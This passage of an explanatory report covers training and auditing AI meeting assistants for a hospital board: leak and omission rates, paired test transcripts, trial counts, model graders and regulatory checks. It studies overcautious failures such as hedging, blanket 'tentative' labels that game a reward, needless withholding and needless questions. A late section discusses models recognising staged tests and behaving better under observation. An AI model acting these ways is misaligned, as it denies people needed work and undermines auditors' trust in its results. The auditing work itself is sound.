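On the questions with missing evidence, this reward and ordinary right-or-wrong training produced almost the same accuracy, at 62.1% and 63.0%, but the reward reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On other kinds of questions the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the improvement carried over only partly, and a model trained on trivia would still need training on meetings. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), when the correct labels are known, as they are in synthetic data, developers can train on such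 a score directly without reinforcement learning.

In a simulated meeting, the correct answer can be that nothing was clearly decided. If the designer wrote a budget discussion that settled nothing, an assistant can correctly label it "tentative" with 95% confidence. The grader should therefore treat "tentative" and "disputed" like any other decision status, and score the model's confidence in its choice separately.

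### Withholding everything and hedging everything

Training a model to avoid leaks can also make it leave out necessary information. Tamber and colleagues trained one grader on people's judgements about leaks and overall preferences, but not on their judgements about omissions. Small models trained with this grader leaked less, but 59% to 70% of their responses left out something the task needed. The researchers gave a second grader people's full comments on similar responses, including what people thought was missing. The share of one model's responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19.1% to 26.1% with the first grader and to 32.6% with the second. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% without this training.

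The researchers also penalised responses shorter than half the average length of two reference responses, because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. Trainers of a meeting assistant would have to use good minutes as the reference, or the penalty would teach it to pad its own. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains the model to imitate two versions of itself instead of optimising a single score. One version is given explanations of why the task needs certain facts, and the other is given explanations of why other facts should stay out. The model learns to write text that both versions assign high probability to.

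When an assistant records decisions, the corresponding failure is hedging. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling two GPT-4o models to abstain when evidence was missing stopped their false answers, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls this trade-off. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "unclear" always 0.9, an assistant that was 85% sure of the clinic vote would score higher on average by calling it unclear.

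Marking "tentative" as wrong when the board clearly voted removes the incentive to use that label for everything, but only if the training meetings contain enough clear votes. Designers who care about ambiguity may include too few. If 80 of 100 practice decisions were ambiguous, an assistant could label all 100 "tentative" and be right 80 times. Most real board decisions are routine, so most practice decisions should be too.

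## How the behaviour could be audited

A board that buys a meeting assistant needs to know how often it breaks the rules, both before the purchase and afterwards. Five rates would cover most of what matters:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Leak rate | Closed items from which someone received information they were not entitled to, as a share of all closed items |
| False-decision rate | Recorded decisions that the board did not make, or made differently, as a share of all recorded decisions |
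| Missed-dissent rate | Dissents missing from the record, as a share of all dissents that belonged in it |
| Needless-question rate | Questions whose answer was already clear or would have changed nothing, as a share of all questions asked |
| Needless-withholding rate | Facts the assistant kept from a reader who needed them and was entitled to them, as a share of all such facts |

An assistant can do well on leaks, false decisions and dissents while being useless. If it sends everyone a blank page, it never leaks and never records a false decision. If it asks the secretary about every remark, it will probably not miss a dissent, but it will save the secretary little or no work. The needless-withholding rate detects the first problem, and the needless-question rate detects the second.

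Goel and Gurevych correct for refusals by dividing an agent's leak rate by the share of tasks it did not refuse. This raised the rate for one model, Kimi K2.6, from 62% to 80%. Auditors should still count tasks that the agent tried and failed to finish, because one agent in the study leaked medical information during a failed calendar action.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores an agent's questions by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap in the agent's information, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Suppose the budget discussion leaves two real gaps, and the assistant asks ten questions, of which two resolve the gaps and eight are needless. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 20%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or about 33%.

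AI agents often ask needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) analysed 609 questions that agents asked during computer tasks. Only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% were irrelevant. *LHAW* (2026) also classes a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer. A board should not count a confirmation as unnecessary if its own rules require it, such as a check before a summary goes out.

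### Staged meetings and paired transcripts

Before buying an assistant, the hospital can test it on invented meetings with planted secrets. The script might include a pay rise of $41,300, because an unusual number is easy to search for in every summary, task and email. Reading the script aloud in the boardroom would also test the microphones and speech recognition. Afterwards, someone can pose as the chief executive and ask the assistant what happened in the meeting.

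Someone must also play the secretary and answer the assistant's questions. Using a model for this is risky. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Answers written in advance would be safer.

Paired transcripts make the test more precise. The designer changes one fact in a transcript and checks whether the record changes as it should. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody can specify a single perfect output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many such tests. For example, swapping capital and small letters should not affect how a program classifies a text's tone, but adding a negation should.

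One pair for the hospital assumes its rules allow a decision without a vote if the chair asks for objections and hears none. In both versions, a member says, "Let's go with the lower figure, then, subject to finance." The chair asks, "Any objections?", pauses, and says, "Thank you. On to the lawsuit." Nobody speaks during the pause in version A, but in version B another member says, "Yes, we haven't seen the staffing costs."

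| Part of the record | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget status | Agreed without a vote | Tentative |
| Condition | Subject to finance | Subject to finance |
| Objection | None | The board had not seen the staffing costs |
| Clinic vote | Closed, 5 to 2 | Closed, 5 to 2 |

An assistant that calls everything tentative gets the budget status right in version B but wrong in version A, so an assistant should pass only if it gets both versions right. The clinic vote is included to check that the change does not affect anything else.

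Another pair could have identical wording and differ only in the attendance log. If the quorum is seven and one of seven members leaves the call before the budget item, the assistant should warn that the board may have lost its quorum. Pairs that differ only in the chief executive's pay, like those proposed for training, can test for leaks.

Assistants that answer questions about old meetings need a similar test. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) altered the documents that question-answering systems draw on. In one case, the researchers inserted contradictory information about a yoga studio's new offering, and the system still answered "virtual reality meditation classes". The hospital could correct a decision in its stored minutes and check whether the assistant keeps giving the old version.

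It is hard to change exactly one fact in a record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove single facts from medical notes, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In the failed attempts, the fact usually still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An audit designer who deletes an objection from a transcript must therefore also look for later remarks that refer to it.

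### How many trials are enough

Suppose an assistant passes every test. If its true leak rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The table applies this to a hospital whose board and committees hold 200 closed meetings a year.

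| Test result | True leak rate could be as high as | Expected leaks a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks in 300 trials | 1.0% | 2 |
| One leak in 300 trials | 1.6% | 3 |
| No leaks in 3,000 trials | 0.1% | 0.2 |

If 300 trials produce no leaks, there could therefore still be up to about two leaks a year. Lowering that upper limit to a rate of 0.1%, or one leak in five years, takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

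These figures assume independent trials. If the hospital writes 30 meetings and requests summaries for ten readers of each, the 300 summaries are not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands a meeting may leak to several readers. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per meeting and r is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 summaries count as about 55 independent trials, and the leak rate could be as high as 5%. Fox and colleagues faced the same problem with notes from the same consultation, and treated each consultation as the unit in their statistical tests.

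Writing three thousand different meetings is affordable only if a model writes most of them. The test result applies only to the version tested, so a vendor that updates its model every month should repeat the test every month. It also comes from staged meetings, which may be easier or harder to handle than real ones.

### Whether models can do the grading

Reading thousands of summaries by hand is impractical, so other models are the obvious graders. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) tested how well models find errors in summaries of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long, and two trained annotators checked each summary for ten types of error.

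Five of the ten error types concern speakers and turns: wrong turn sequence, missed turn, speaker misattribution, speaker identity bias, and viewpoint distortion, which means presenting a speaker's statement as fact. The other five concern what was said within a turn: wrong linking, changed meaning, extrinsic conversation, extrinsic context, and missed conversation.

The table gives hospital examples of eight types and the balanced accuracy of four models that judged the summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed summaries that a model flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing scores 50%.

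| Error | Example at the hospital | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | An objection made before the vote appears after it | 78% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| Missed turn | A member's only remark is missing | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Speaker misattribution | A visitor's proposal appears as the chair's | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Viewpoint distortion | "The clinic loses money", when a director only claimed this | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
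| Wrong linking | "Subject to finance" appears beside the clinic vote | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Changed meaning | A question about the lower figure becomes a statement | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Extrinsic conversation | The chair "thanked finance", but never did | 63% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Extrinsic context | The summary adds its own reason for closing the clinic | 73% | 73% | 64% | 64% |

Speaker identity bias, such as assuming someone's gender, never occurred in these summaries. Missed conversation, which means leaving out any detail at all, occurred in 73% of summaries, and Ramnath and colleagues considered it too strict a standard to test the judges on. Among the other error types, 30% of summaries missed a turn and 21% had a viewpoint distortion. Viewpoint distortion is harmless in many summaries, but minutes that state a director's claim as fact could mislead a court.

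The judges were worst at detecting changed meaning, the error closest to a false decision. Even GPT-5 did barely better than guessing. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept changes that the annotators did not, and say that better prompts might have raised the scores. All four judges are also more than a year old, and short chats with an assistant are simpler than board meetings.

A mediocre judge is especially unhelpful when errors are rare. For example, a judge might catch 70% of false decisions and wrongly flag 30% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 recorded decisions are false, it would flag 14 of them along with 294 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be right.

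Missed dissents are harder to detect because an omission leaves no text to inspect. Fox and colleagues had AI models score pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. The models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement did not produce a usable detector.

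Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one worked better than asking "is anything missing?", but it still missed most omissions. One version caught 25% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. The thresholds that worked on these notes did not work on notes from commercial products, so a hospital would have to calibrate any such checker on its own minutes.

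Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions without asking a judge anything. They change one fact in a meeting transcript, keep the summary fixed, and measure how much less probable a model finds that summary:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here S is the summary, X the original transcript, X′ the altered one, and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's words. Δ should be large if the summary covers the fact and close to zero if it omits it. In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, the method distinguished the summary that omitted a fact from the one that included it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best text-based method. After the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the success rate fell to between 59% and 62%, so the method reacts partly to wording instead of meaning.

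Staged meetings avoid much of this difficulty because the designer knows which fact to look for. The grader can answer a narrow question, such as "Does the record include a member's objection to the lower figure?" Explicit leaks are also fairly easy to grade. Goel and Gurevych's text-matching program and their model judge agreed on 98% of leak verdicts, but on only 85% of verdicts about whether a message included the information it should. People should still check a random sample of the results, including summaries the grader passed.

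### Auditing real meetings

Once the assistant is in use, the simplest audit is to compare its drafts with the approved minutes. If the secretary changes "approved" to "discussed", the draft may have recorded a decision that nobody made. But the secretary also removes accurate material to keep the minutes short, so each change needs a reason, such as "wrong", "unnecessary" or "confidential". Without reasons, thorough drafts would count against the assistant.

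The comparison finds only errors that someone corrected. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If the hospital's secretary caught a third of false decisions and corrected four in a year, there would have been about 12 in total. If the secretary also took handwritten notes of motions and votes, the auditor could use them to look for the other eight.

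The software can log each delivery without keeping the text, so that an auditor can check who received what. Each entry needs the time, recipient, item number, document version and the rule that allowed the delivery. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, lets the auditor confirm later which version was sent. The log would show if the chief executive had received the closed pay record, but not if the pay decision had ended up in the open task list. Access to the log also needs to be restricted, because it shows that a closed item existed and who took part.

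Participants can report errors that neither comparison would find. The assistant could send each member the entries they are entitled to see, with a button to contest each one, and the auditor could count how many objections the board upheld. A low count is weak evidence of accuracy if few members open their entries. It is even weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since someone who receives confidential information by mistake may choose not to report it.

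### Audits that create new readers

An auditor, human or automated, has to know what was said in closed sessions to measure leaks from them, so an audit can itself cause a leak. The auditor also needs records that a careful board would delete. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that England's health service accepts monitoring a tool's performance as a possible reason to keep such material.

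An internal auditor can read real records and understand the hospital's customs, but becomes one more person who knows the directors' opinions. If the auditor reports to the chief executive, they should not see the pay discussion. An outside auditor is more independent, but showing them the lawyer's advice may endanger legal privilege.

Synthetic meetings let auditors test the assistant without showing real secrets to anyone new, and the auditors know the correct answers. They are the best way to estimate the leak rate, provided they resemble the hospital's meetings. The board could base them on its open sessions and add invented closed-session items.

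Alternatively, software inside the hospital's own systems can check real closed records and report only totals. The records then stay where they are, but the models that are easiest to run locally may be poor graders, as Qwen2.5 32B was in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Totals can also reveal too much. If the board held one closed session in March and the report lists one disputed closed decision that month, readers can tell which session the decision came from.

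A sensible audit would use synthetic meetings to measure leaks, automatic checks for real records of closed sessions, and human auditors for open business. When an automatic check flags an item from a closed session, a director who attended can review it, so no one else learns what was said.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that realises a meeting is staged may behave better than it would in a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the models could pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. A company's newer models generally did better than its older ones. These figures are probably an upper limit on how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

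Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a model recognises it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

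Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is as a test, alongside its results. The hospital could show the model a sample of the staged transcripts in a separate session and ask whether they look real. It could also compare the assistant's error rate in staged open meetings with its rate in real ones. If the assistant makes far fewer mistakes in the staged meetings, its clean record on leaks deserves less trust.

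### What regulators already require

The closest existing checks concern AI scribes, which write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave vendors two simulated recordings before approving 20 vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found errors in the notes from all 20. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one recording.

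Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score and had no pass mark, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. The Auditor General recommended live demonstrations and a sign-off feature for doctors to confirm that they have checked each note. Two recordings are also far too few, because by the formula above, a vendor with two perfect notes could still have errors in up to 78% of its notes.

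Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports a consultant's objection that better systems have appeared since the tests. That may well be true, but it is a reason to repeat the tests rather than rely on the old approvals.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually after purchase. It also tells them to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, so they can compare the supplier's reported performance with what they observe themselves. Suppliers on the national register must explain how they monitor performance, but they certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

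These rules cover clinical notes, not board minutes, and none of them sets a maximum leak rate or addresses whether a record preserves dissent. A hospital board can still borrow one idea from NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, which says that contracts should give the buyer rights to monitor performance and audit compliance. The board should secure those rights before it signs, including permission to run staged meetings and access to the delivery logs, because a vendor has little reason to grant them afterwards.
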